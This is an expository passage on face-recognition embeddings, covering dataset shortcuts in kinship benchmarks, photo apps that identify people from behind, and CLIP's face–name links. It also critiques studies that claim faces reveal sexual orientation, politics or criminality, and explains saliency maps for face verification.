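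The classifier had an error rate of about 7% on 323,236 pairs it had not seen. Dawson and colleagues then ran it on five kinship benchmarks and counted "same photo" as "related". They fitted only the threshold and the crop size to the new task. The table compares the classifier's accuracy (in per cent) with the published results they collected.

| Benchmark | Same-photo classifier | Published methods, average | Published methods, best | People |
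|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| TSKinFace | 88.6 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 79.5 |
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8 | 78.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7 | 79.2 | 94.4 | 67.2 |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6 | 67.2 | 74.9 | no figure |

Dawson and colleagues say their classifier matches or beats most published methods, which is true on KinFaceW-II and TSKinFace, but it scores below the average on the other three benchmarks. It beat people on all four benchmarks that have a human score.

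A rough calculation suggests why the scores differ so much. Let p be the share of related pairs that come from one photograph, and suppose that unrelated pairs never do. If the classifier is right about the photograph 93% of the time, as in its own test, it accepts 93% of the related pairs that share a photograph and 7% of those that do not. It also rejects 93% of the unrelated pairs. Its accuracy as a kinship test is then

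$$\tfrac12\bigl[0.93\,p+0.07\,(1-p)\bigr]+\tfrac12\cdot 0.93=0.5+0.43\,p$$

An accuracy of 90.2% corresponds to a p of about 93%, and 58.6% to a p of 20%. These values fit how the collections were built. *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship* (2018), a survey, reports that the relatives in KinFaceW-II come from the same image, whereas Families in the Wild has several pictures of many of its people. Both values are only indications, because the classifier may have a different error rate on these collections and may also label two pictures taken by one camera at one event as "same photo".

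### The traces were already in a face-recognition network

Dawson and colleagues built the classifier on VGG-M-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise people, and froze its settings. VGG-M-Face turned each face into a list of 4,096 numbers, and only the layers that compared the two lists were new. Any information about the photograph that the classifier used therefore had to be in those numbers, so training VGG-M-Face to tell people apart had not removed the traces of the photograph.

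The face detector also cropped the photographs tightly, often cutting off chins, ears and the tops of heads, and the classifier did best with these crops on three of the five benchmarks. The crops contain little background, so the classifier probably got much of its answer from the lighting, sharpness and colour of the face itself.

This makes it plausible that a shared photograph raises the similarity score of two strangers, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much. The 4,096 numbers come from an intermediate layer, and the layers after it may discard some of the traces. A classifier trained to find a trace can also pick up information that hardly changes the cosine between two embeddings. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare the scores of impostor pairs from the same photograph with those of impostor pairs from different photographs.

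### Did earlier kinship models use the shortcut?

Dawson and colleagues showed that a program with no knowledge of kinship can score 90.2% on KinFaceW-II, so a score of 90% on that benchmark is no evidence that a program recognises relatives. They go further and conclude that deep networks built to verify kinship probably rely mainly on the shared photograph. Their experiment does not show that any particular earlier program did so, because they compared their classifier with published scores and did not run the earlier programs.

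Those scores give some reason to doubt that the published methods depended on the photograph as heavily as the same-photo classifier did. The classifier did 13.4 percentage points better on KinFaceW-II than on KinFaceW-I, which has fewer pairs from shared photographs, while the published methods did only 3.7 points better on average. Some of that smaller gap may come from the larger size of KinFaceW-II, which gives a program more examples to learn from. On Families in the Wild, the best published method scored 16 points higher than the classifier, so it must have used something that the classifier could not detect.

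A program that does well on a kinship benchmark may not be detecting family likeness. If the benchmark pairs parents with random children, some pairs will differ in ancestry, and in some the child will even look older than the supposed parent. A program can reject such pairs without comparing any inherited features. Dawson and colleagues warn about these cues and point out that their own classifier cannot detect many of them because it was trained on unrelated people.

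Older evidence also suggests that the photograph matters. According to Dawson and colleagues, a team led by Miguel Bordallo López compared only the average colour of the two pictures in 2016 and got results comparable to those of kinship methods on both KinFaceW collections. *Kinship verification via correlation calculation-based multi-task learning* (Qin, Liu and Gui, 2025) lists twelve representative methods from 2014 to 2017, only one of which uses a deep network. The colour result shows that the cue is simple enough that the other eleven could have picked it up too.

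Anyone who still has one of these programs could check whether it relies on the photograph by testing it on unrelated people from the same photo and relatives from different photos. A program that does would accept two colleagues photographed together at an office party and reject a mother and daughter photographed in different decades. Dawson and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers use a same-photo classifier to remove the cue or make it equally common among related and unrelated pairs.

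### Kinship benchmarks since 2018

*Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship* concluded in the same year that collections with pairs of faces from the same photo are biased and unsuitable for kinship verification. Families in the Wild, with about 1,000 families, became the main benchmark for large competitions. Scores on it have risen slowly. *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (Robinson, Shao and Fu, 2020) reports a best result of 78% at that time, compared with 97% on the KinFaceW collections. *The 5th Recognizing Families in the Wild Data Challenge* (Robinson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which the winning team reached 80%, with no family appearing in both the training and the test pictures. *Kinship Representation Learning with Face Componential Relation* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 82.0%.

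Families in the Wild also varies more in age, pose and picture quality, so the difference between 97% and 82% doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes. The 82% isn't free of the shortcut either, because the same-photo classifier did better than chance on an earlier edition of this benchmark. Su and colleagues start from AdaFace, the face-recognition network in the beard experiments, and add a module that compares regions of one face with regions of the other. They want the network to compare noses and eyes as a person would, but nothing in the module prevents it from comparing the light on the two noses.

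The organisers of the 2021 competition also tested an ordinary face-recognition network, SphereFace, as a baseline. They classed two people as related if the cosine similarity between their embeddings passed a threshold. This method was right for 64% of the pairs. Relatives therefore score higher than strangers in a system built to establish identity, but the difference is small, and some of it may come from shared photographs instead of inherited resemblance. When the competing teams searched 31,787 pictures for a person's relatives, the best systems placed at least one relative among the first five results in 60% of searches. Every person whose relatives they searched for had at least one among the pictures, but someone looking for a missing child's family could not assume this.

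The older collections remain in use. Nazari, Moghadam and Borzoei (2025) tested their kinship method on KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II, and Qin and colleagues tested theirs on KinFaceW, nine years after the colour experiment. Qin and colleagues mention that privacy concerns keep kinship collections small, which is one reason for the shortage of alternatives.

*KFC* (2023), which merges six kinship collections into one, defends including pairs from the same photograph by arguing that people will use kinship software on faces cropped from one picture. People may well use it that way to sort a family album, but friends and neighbours also appear in photographs with the family. A program that has learned to treat a shared photograph as a sign of kinship would label them as relatives too. A benchmark for this use needs many unrelated people from the same photograph, which the older collections lack.

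Voice recordings raise a similar problem. *A New Transformer-Based Approach for Audio-Based Kinship Verification* (2026) reports that kinship models trained on speech from one environment do poorly on speech from another, regardless of the size of the training collection. The models may have learned the recording conditions, although differences between the speakers in the collections could also contribute to the poor results.

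### Networks that recognise whole people

Cameras often photograph people from too far away, or at too steep an angle, to identify them by their faces. Engineers have therefore trained networks on pictures of whole bodies, including pictures of the same person in different clothes. Metz, Hill and colleagues examined four such networks of different designs in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025). All four were trained on the same core set of about 1.9 million pictures of 4,788 people, drawn from nine collections.

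Metz and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on embeddings to test whether the embeddings contain a given piece of information. They trained one probe to predict whether a person was walking towards the camera or across its view, and another to predict which of three collections the picture came from. They trained the second probe on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so it could not succeed by remembering individuals. The embeddings of all four networks contained both kinds of information. Networks that identified people more accurately even tended to have embeddings with more information about the viewpoint.

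The embeddings probably carry information about the source for the same reason they carry information about the red-framed glasses in the earlier example. If each person appears in only one of the nine collections, responding to the collection helps the network tell people apart. But training on hard examples works against this shortcut, because the strangers closest to a person in the embeddings will often come from the same collection.

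Metz and colleagues suggest that the embeddings retain apparently trivial details of image quality, imaging conditions or the camera, but say more experiments are needed to find out which. The collections also show different people in different places, so the probe may partly be detecting a style of dress or a type of street. This is less of a concern for the viewpoint probe, because the same people walked in both directions. However, the same person could appear in both halves of that test's image set, which makes it easier than a test on new people.

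The body-recognition networks also used information from the face, which their designers had not singled out. When Metz and colleagues covered the faces with black boxes, accuracy fell on almost every measure. The networks could also identify people to some degree from cropped faces alone, although nobody had trained them on face crops. A match by such a system may therefore depend partly on the person's face.

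Developers can weaken some traces of the photograph by randomly altering the training pictures. *Recognizing People in Photos Through Private On-Device Machine Learning* (2021), Apple's account of how its Photos app identifies people, describes shifting colours, turning some pictures grey, blurring them and adding compression flaws. A person's pictures then no longer share one colour cast or level of sharpness, so these cues become less useful for telling people apart. Apple says such changes can bring major gains in accuracy, but it doesn't report how much information about the camera remains in the embeddings.

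### Photo apps that name people from behind

In some products, the engineers want the system to use more than the face. In June 2023 the journalist Rita El Khoury found that Google Photos had put her husband's name on pictures that show him from behind (*Google confirms Photos can now "facially" recognize you from behind*, Android Authority, 2023). She had photographed him for years as he walked and hiked, and the app had never found a face in those pictures. Now many appeared under his name, including some she had uploaded a couple of years earlier.

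Google told El Khoury that it had improved its models so that the app can better group people by clothing and "other visual cues" across pictures taken within a similar period. If she had photographed her husband's face on the same walk, the app could carry his name over to the picture of his back without having learned to recognise the back of his head. Google's *Set up & manage your face groups*, an undated help page, also says that the app may use the time of a photo and a person's clothing when no face is visible.

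El Khoury estimated that the app had correctly tagged 80 to 85% of the pictures that showed her husband from behind or showed only part of his face. Android Central's *Google Photos can recognize people's faces in photos where there are none* repeats her estimate without testing it, so the figure rests on one person's impression of one photo library. The app also detected a person in two pictures taken in the same place within the same minute, but named her husband in only one. Time and clothing were presumably almost identical, so something else must have caused the difference, perhaps the "other visual cues", which Google does not list.

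El Khoury wondered whether two people could fool the app by swapping clothes. That would be a good test of Google's explanation. If the explanation is right, the app would give each person the other's name, at least in pictures from behind. If it still named them correctly, it would have to be using something else, such as build or hair. Her article does not report anyone trying this.

Apple gives a much more detailed account of how such a design can work. One network finds the faces and upper bodies in a picture, and two others turn each face and each upper body into separate embeddings. The app then forms groups in two passes.

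In the first pass, Apple's app compares upper bodies only within the same "moment", a set of pictures grouped by time and place, because people usually keep the same clothes on throughout. If a picture shows both face and upper body, the app can use a weighted sum of the face and upper-body distances. If it shows only an upper body, the app uses the upper-body distance alone. The app never separates two pictures that it has joined, so Apple keeps this pass strict, which produces many small groups. In the second pass, the app ignores clothing and merges groups from different moments by their faces.

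Suppose a man in a red jacket looks into the camera beside a lake, then turns away for the next picture. In the first pass, the app groups the two pictures by the jacket. In the second pass, it uses his face to link the lakeside group to his pictures from a birthday party three years earlier. The picture of his back is now filed under the same name as the birthday pictures, although the app never compared them directly and they may have nothing visible in common. The link comes from two ordinary comparisons, but a user who sees only the picture of his back and the birthday pictures can easily find it uncanny.

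The same design is likely to cause certain mistakes, such as confusing two players in the same team shirt photographed from behind at one match, because the first pass has very little to tell them apart. Apple says it carefully tuned its thresholds so that the upper-body comparison would not reduce overall accuracy, but it gives no error rate for pictures without a face.

Apple's account, published two years before El Khoury's discovery, mentions matching people whose faces are not visible at all. Although it does not prove that Google's app works the same way, it shows that an app can produce what she saw without any special ability to recognize the backs of heads. Her case also differs from the kinship benchmarks because the engineers at Google and Apple chose clothing as a cue and could explain it when asked, whereas the benchmarks' makers had introduced their cue by accident.

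### Names that come from captions

A general image model can link a face to a name even if nobody trained it to recognise faces. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million pictures from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. One network turns the picture into an embedding, a second network does the same for the text, and training brings each picture close to its own text and away from the others. For a picture with embedding $u_i$ and a set of texts with embeddings $v_j$, the loss is

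$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}$$

Training also uses the formula in the other direction, from text to picture. The number τ controls how strongly small differences in the cosine affect the loss. Su and colleagues train their kinship network with the same type of loss, using a relative's picture in place of the text.

In a hypothetical example, two pictures each show a woman speaking at a lectern, and their captions differ only in the women's names. If the model cannot match the names to the pictures, it gives both captions the same cosine, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If it learns to give the right caption 0.32 and the wrong one 0.28, the loss falls to about 0.02 with τ at 0.01. The model therefore lowers its loss by learning which name goes with which picture. It can use a woman's face to do this, but the party logo on her lectern would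 also work if it appears in most of her pictures. The model can thus come to associate a name with a setting as well as a face.

In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) used these links to test whether a person's pictures were in a model's training data. They gave the model several pictures of one person and a long list of possible names, and had it choose the best match. If it chose the right name, they concluded that the person's pictures were in the training data. This inference was highly accurate in their experiments on CLIP models. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a model has no way to link a face to a name it has never seen with that face. It is less safe to conclude from a wrong choice that the person was absent, because a model may fail to name someone who appeared only a few times or without a caption that gave the name.

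In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) searched for pictures that strongly activate single neurons (the small units that make up a network) in CLIP. They found some neurons that respond to one public figure. One responds to photographs and drawings of Donald Trump and to his written name. It also responds, more weakly, to political associates such as Mike Pence. The two men often appeared in the same news pictures and captions, which is enough for a model trained on captions to connect them even though they do not look alike.

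## Claims that face embeddings reveal hidden traits

CLIP learned from captions to connect faces with names, but a face-recognition network learns only which pictures show the same person. Even so, researchers have used such networks' embeddings to train classifiers that guess people's sexual orientation or politics better than chance. Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy without knowing whether it responds to jaw shape, make-up or camera angle, and several teams have tried to find out. The longest dispute concerns *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University.

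### A classifier trained on dating photographs

Wang and Kosinski used over 35,000 pictures from a US dating site. All the people pictured were white and had described themselves as gay or straight, according to *Author Note*, Wang and Kosinski's reply to critics, last updated in 2022. The two researchers cropped each picture to the face and ran it through VGG-Face, a network that others had trained to recognise celebrities.

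Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis, rebuilt the classifier and describes how it works. VGG-Face turns the crop into 4,096 numbers, and a statistical method compresses these into a shorter list, $z$. A logistic regression then turns the list into a probability:

$$P(\text{gay})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k z_k)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ so that the result is high for gay people in the training pictures and low for straight people. Training does not change VGG-Face, so the classifier is a kind of linear probe.

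The classifier's score, called the AUC ("area under the curve"), is the share of random pairs of one gay and one straight person in which it gives the gay person the higher probability of being gay. Guessing would score 0.5. With one picture per person, Wang and Kosinski's classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five pictures, it reached 0.91 and 0.83. People who judged the photographs reached 0.61 and 0.54.

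Wang and Kosinski also built a classifier that used only the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the line of the jaw. With five pictures per person, it reached 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63.

### From pairs to a population

An AUC of 0.91 does not mean that 91% of the people whom the classifier labels gay are gay. Every pair in the test contains exactly one gay person, whereas in the general population most people are straight, and even a small error rate among them produces many wrong labels. Let $p$ be the share of gay men in a population, $t$ the share of gay men whom the classifier labels gay, and $f$ the share of straight men whom it labels gay. The share of its "gay" labels that are right, called the precision, is

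$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose that 70 men in a group of 1,000 are gay and that the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width for gay and straight men. With an AUC of 0.81, a cut-off with the same error rate for both labels 73% of each correctly. The classifier finds 51 of the 70 gay men but also labels 249 of the 930 straight men as gay, so only 17% of its "gay" labels are right. With an AUC of 0.91, about 27% are right.

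A stricter cut-off makes the labels more reliable but misses more people. Kosinski and Wang give figures for 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and an AUC of 0.91. The last column of the table follows from those figures.

| Men labelled gay | Actually gay | Actually straight | Gay men missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 61 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 47 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 23 |

Kosinski and Wang argue that the classifier is dangerous even though it would mislabel many people. Of the ten men it ranked most likely to be gay, nine were, while a random ten would include fewer than one on average. In some countries, a gay man can be killed if he is exposed. A government that persecutes gay people might also care little about the straight men it accuses by mistake.

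Their reply is less careful when it compares the 91% with the 93% accuracy of labelling everyone straight. The 91% is the share of pairs put in the right order, while the 93% is the share of people given the right label, so comparing their sizes isn't useful. According to the table, labelling the top 30 men as gay would give 54 wrong labels out of 1,000, fewer than the 70 from labelling everyone straight.

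In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object that researchers produce misleadingly precise numbers when they isolate such judgements from their social context. According to Leuner, they also raise the base-rate problem and suggest that a classifier should report a third category, "unsure", when its score is inconclusive.

### Face shape or self-presentation

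Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that their classifier rated most likely to be gay or straight. In these composites, the gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, while the lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women. The researchers connected these differences with the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that male hormone levels before birth affect both the face and later sexual orientation. The lesbians also wore less eye make-up, and straight men and lesbians more often wore baseball caps, judging by a shadow on the forehead.

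They gave several reasons to think the classifier relied on face shape. VGG-Face has to recognise a person across different pictures, which should make it less sensitive to anything that person can easily change. The classifier was about as accurate on Facebook photographs, so it did not depend on dating profiles. Heat maps showed that it responded to the face and ignored the background. The outline of the face, which a person cannot easily change, also predicted orientation by itself.

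Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and the Princeton psychologist Alexander Todorov found more ordinary explanations for most of this. For *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore less eyeshadow than straight women. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than men in that age group who were attracted to men.

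The survey also let them test Wang and Kosinski's suggestion that gay men's sparser beards might come from lower exposure to male hormones before birth. Among men in their 40s, those attracted to men had as much facial hair as the others, which is easier to explain by fashion than by hormones. Wang and Kosinski also suggested hormones as the reason the composite straight man had darker skin, but straight men in the survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could explain the difference instead.

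Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed that camera angle explains the apparent differences in face shape. A selfie taken from slightly below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose and forehead, and one taken from above does the opposite. If straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women tend to hold it high, the composites would differ in just the way Wang and Kosinski describe, even if the faces had the same shape. The nostrils are more visible in the composites of straight men and lesbians, which supports this idea. Facial outlines and landmark positions also change with the angle, so they cannot be used to distinguish a difference in camera angle from a difference in face shape.

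The network's original training does not guarantee that its embeddings exclude details specific to a photo either, as the same-photo classifier showed for a related network. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite experiments by the researcher Tom White with VGG-Face itself, in which a classifier trained on the embeddings told happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time and another identified faces turned to the right without an error in 576 test pictures. A heat map cannot show whether a classifier relies on facial structure, because a bright patch over the eyes could reflect their shape or the make-up around them.

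Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used the survey answers to guess which of two women was a lesbian. They were right for 63% of pairs when they chose the woman who didn't wear eyeshadow and tossed a coin if both or neither did. Adding six more questions, including ones about hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the classifier's 71% from one photograph. Guessing by height, a physical difference, was much less accurate, as choosing the taller woman was right for only 51% of pairs.

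This shows that information about grooming is enough to reach the accuracy reported for women. It does not show that the classifier used that information, because two methods can be equally accurate for different reasons. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also give no such figure for men, for whom the classifier did considerably better. Nor do the survey answers prove that people wore eyeshadow or glasses in their profile pictures. Testing the explanation properly required changing or removing the proposed cues in the photographs.

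### Blurred faces and thin borders

Leuner collected 20,910 pictures of 10,372 people from three dating sites, without restricting country or ethnicity. With one picture per person, the rebuilt classifier reached an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, so the basic finding held on independent data. A second classifier, which used only distances between facial landmarks, reached 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women.

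Leuner then shrank each face to a grid of five by five pixels, which leaves only 75 colour values and no recognisable nose or jaw. A classifier trained on these grids reached 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, about as high as the classifier based on face shape. Brightness and colour alone can therefore predict about as well as the measurements that Wang and Kosinski had taken as evidence about the face. The cue may not be lighting, because even a grid this coarse can show a beard as a dark patch near the bottom or a cap as one near the top.

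Other tests gave less support to the critics' explanations. Leuner balanced the pictures so that half of the gay men and half of the straight men had facial hair, and the classifier still reached about 0.67. Balancing for glasses gave nearly the same result. No head angle had a correlation above 0.16 with sexual orientation. That is a limited test of the selfie explanation, because Leuner had already discarded faces tilted up or down by more than ten degrees, and a classifier may still use small differences in angle in combination with other cues.

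Leuner also ran three classifiers on portraits of Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, who had each posed twice, once to look stereotypically gay and once to look stereotypically straight. Each classifier gave both portraits of the same person the same label. Leuner puts the chance of this at 1 in 512 if every label were an independent coin toss, but notes that similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes in each pair may have helped the blurred-image classifier. With only six portraits of three people, the test provides little evidence about grooming in general.

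The sources of the photographs are a more serious problem. All the pictures of straight people came from one general dating site. That site had too few gay users, so Leuner added a site for gay men and another for lesbians. Before filtering, the added sites supplied about 90% of the pictures of gay men and 93% of those of lesbians. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting which site had processed a picture. Leuner notes that sites and phones may compress photographs differently and leave traces that a classifier can easily detect. Training and testing only on pictures from the general site would remove this cue. Leuner does not report such a test, although the general site had supplied 11,030 pictures of gay men and 5,951 of lesbians before filtering.

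The details of the face-shape results also differed between the two studies. In Wang and Kosinski's study, the face outline was at least as informative as any other part of the face, and the classifiers did better for men. In Leuner's, the eyes were among the best predictors, the outline was among the worst, and the classifiers did better for women. If one biological difference caused both results, the same parts of the face should matter in both. The mismatch weakens the biological explanation but does not rule it out, because the samples differed in ethnicity and age, and Leuner suspects that some straight transgender women among the users made the female groups easier to separate.

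Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered more and more of each picture until only a thin border of background remained. A classifier still did significantly better than chance on the border. The brightness of the red, green and blue in the whole picture, just three values, also carried some information about orientation, and gay men had uploaded brighter pictures on average. These results show that cropping to the face had not removed everything else, though they do not prove that the original classifier relied on the background when the whole face was available.

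Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. Both did predict sexual orientation from self-posted photographs, but the results with blurred and masked pictures weaken the claim that face shape explains the accuracy. Kosinski and Wang answer that predictions based on grooming would still threaten privacy, because people make many grooming choices unconsciously and would find them hard to change. Dawei Wang agrees about the danger and adds that users cannot protect themselves by masking or blurring their pictures.

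*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) examines how models that handle both pictures and text alter a photograph when prompted to make the person look gay or straight. When the altered pictures were cropped to the face, the two sets had a separability of 0.85, compared with 0.52 for control groups. The mouths also differed in how wide and how open they were, so part of the difference was expression. The pictures show what the models associate with the words "gay" and "straight" and are not evidence of how gay and straight people actually look.

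### Doubts about the original data

In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski shared. He reports that the reanalysts shuffled the data five million times and repeated the procedure that Wang and Kosinski had used to select people. The procedure always left between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians, but the published table has 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians. After another shuffle, of a later version of the data, every AUC was below 0.57.

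The mismatch in the counts suggests that Wang and Kosinski did not select people quite as they described. The low AUCs would be much more damaging, but they have several possible causes. Wang and Kosinski had added some noise to the shared data to protect people's identities, though they said this should change the results only minimally. A mistake in the reanalysis that mismatched the embeddings and their labels would also push the AUC towards 0.5. Gelman did not run the code and doubts the reanalysts' claim that deliberate ordering of the data is the only viable explanation. Leuner's result does not depend on these data, so it still supports the claim that orientation can be predicted from dating photographs, but it does not confirm the original 0.81.

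### Politics from standardised photographs

Kosinski next applied the method to politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), using pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and dating sites in the United States, Canada and Britain. An algorithm predicted each person's politics from how similar their face was to those of known liberals and conservatives. Given a liberal and a conservative, it correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

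This result means that strangers with the same politics have slightly more similar embeddings on average, which raises their similarity scores. Some of this similarity comes from demographics, because age, gender and ethnicity are related to both faces and voting. When Kosinski controlled for these, the accuracy fell only to 69%. Self-presentation remained a possible explanation, since people had chosen the pictures themselves. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* argues that researchers had not yet confirmed that the face was relevant at all, because nobody had mapped which parts of the photographs informed the predictions.

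*Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023) used laboratory portraits of 591 people recruited at a private university, which removed most of their choices about how they looked in the photo. Everyone wore a black T-shirt, took off jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and wiped their face until no make-up came off. Hair ties and a headband kept their hair back. They sat upright in front of a neutral background, faced the same camera at a fixed distance and relaxed their faces. The researchers cropped the portraits from the hairline to the chin and turned each into an embedding of 256 numbers.

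Kosinski and colleagues used five questions about voting and political attitudes to score each participant from conservative to liberal. They predicted this score from age, gender and perceived ethnicity, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score to get an adjusted score. They then trained a regression on the face embeddings of all participants but one, used it to predict the remaining person's adjusted score, and repeated this for everyone.

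The predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the adjusted scores. If both followed bell curves, the chance of putting two random participants in the right political order would be

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin 0.22}{\pi}\approx 0.57$$

This figure is rough because most participants were liberal and the scores did not form a bell curve. It also cannot be compared directly with the earlier 69%, which came from pairs of one liberal and one conservative. Standardising the photographs may have removed useful cues, but training on 591 people instead of a million would also reduce accuracy.

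Human raters did almost as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, whereas in the 2021 study the algorithm did far better than people. Much of that lead may have come from cues in the photographs that people overlook, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

The laboratory portraits rule out the objection that make-up, beards, hairstyles, clothes, selfie angles or websites produced the correlation. Kosinski and colleagues also applied their model to ordinary photographs of 3,401 politicians from three countries and found a correlation of about 0.13, which makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one group of students. But they point out that voters on the left and right may prefer different kinds of faces, so politicians are an imperfect test.

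Ancestry remains the most obvious alternative explanation. The study recorded it only as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", which three assistants judged from the pictures. An embedding can contain much finer differences, and if people from different parts of Europe or Asia also differ politically, the regression could use those differences. A freshly washed face also still shows weight, suntan and skin condition. Weight could partly explain the finding that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces.

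Kosinski and colleagues describe the correlation as evidence of a link between politics and inherent facial features largely beyond a person's control. But their own list of possible causes includes diet, alcohol, smoking and sunlight, which change the face over time and which people can partly control. They also suggest that people with large jaws may become more dominant because others treat them as dominant. The portraits make it plausible that the face itself contains some information about politics, but they do not show how it got there.

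### Criminality from identity photographs

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, computer scientists in China, posted *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*. They claimed that software could classify people as criminals or non-criminals from a government identity photograph. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the claimed accuracy at nearly 90% and note that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

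An identity photograph leaves less room for self-presentation than a dating profile. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), Wu and Zhang say their pictures were more realistic and of higher quality than those in earlier psychological studies, many of which used computer-generated faces. They report that the pictures of criminals and non-criminals formed two quite distinct groups in the space of face images.

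A classifier's ability to separate convicts from other people is weak evidence that their faces differ, however. If one authority photographs or scans the convicts and another source supplies everyone else, the pictures will differ in lighting, clothing, expression and compression. A classifier would then separate the two groups, just as it could separate photos from Leuner's dating sites. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) conclude in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that inadequate experimental design produced the promising results in this field. In a better experiment, researchers would photograph everyone under the same conditions, as in the laboratory study of politics, and before anyone was arrested, because arrest and prison can change how a person looks.

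Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that any attempt to build such an algorithm must fail. Poor experiments alone would not justify this conclusion, because a better one might still find a small correlation. But the labels are a problem that better photographs cannot fix. Users of a dating site state their own orientation, whereas "criminal" usually means that police arrested someone and a court convicted them. Kosinski and colleagues cite research showing that the impression a face makes on others affects the length of prison sentences. If it also affects who is arrested and convicted, a classifier could learn which faces police and judges distrust. It could then predict convictions even if the face contained no information about who had committed a crime.

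## Changing the picture to see what a match depends on

The arguments over hidden traits lasted so long partly because researchers were comparing photographs that already differed in many ways. Someone with a single puzzling match can instead change one of the two pictures, for example by covering the mouth, then run the system again and measure how much the similarity score changes. Repeating this for every part of the picture gives a saliency map, an overlay marking the regions that raise or lower the score.

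### Why a pair of faces needs its own kind of map

Engineers first built saliency maps for classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a dog, the RISE method covers random parts of it with masks, records the probability the classifier assigns to "dog" each time, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the probability high.

A face-recognition system produces a similarity score for two pictures rather than such a probability, because most of the people it compares were never in its training collection. An explanation therefore has to account for the score of a particular pair. A photograph of a man might match a second photograph because of the eyes and a third because of the beard, so one map of his face cannot explain both matches. Because low scores need explaining too, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency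 Explanations of Face Verification*, produce two maps for each picture, one of the regions that make the pair similar and one of the regions that make it dissimilar.

In *Explainable Face Recognition* (2020), Williford, May and Byrne note that maps for pairs almost always mark the eyes and nose, which does little to explain why a system chose one person over another. So they add a picture of somebody else and look for the regions that bring the search image closer to the first person than to the second. Lu and colleagues object that a system scores each pair independently, without a third picture. They are right about the score, but an investigator with a ranked candidate list may well want to know why one candidate came above the next, and the three-picture version answers that question better.

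### Covering parts of a face at random

Lu and colleagues developed a method called CorrRISE. It uses only the scores, so it also works on a commercial product whose network is secret.

The program makes a mask by placing ten squares, each 30 by 30 pixels, at random on a crop of 112 by 112. It darkens the first picture under the squares, leaves the second picture alone and computes the similarity score. Then it starts again with a new mask, 500 times in all. For each pixel $p$ this gives two lists of 500 numbers: the pixel's visibility $M_k(p)$ under each mask $k$, from 0 for black to 1 for fully visible, and the score $s_k$ that the pair received. The pixel's value on the map is the correlation between the two lists:

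$$S(p)=\frac{\sum_k\bigl(M_k(p)-\bar M(p)\bigr)\bigl(s_k-\bar s\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\bigl(M_k(p)-\bar M(p)\bigr)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k\bigl(s_k-\bar s\bigr)^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages over all masks. Pixels with positive values go on the map of similar regions, and those with negative values on the map of dissimilar regions.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Divide the face into a grid of three strips, and use four masks instead of 500.

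| Mask | Eyes | Nose | Mouth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hidden | hidden | visible | 0.00 |
| 2 | hidden | visible | hidden | 0.30 |
| 3 | visible | hidden | hidden | 0.50 |
| 4 | visible | visible | visible | 0.60 |

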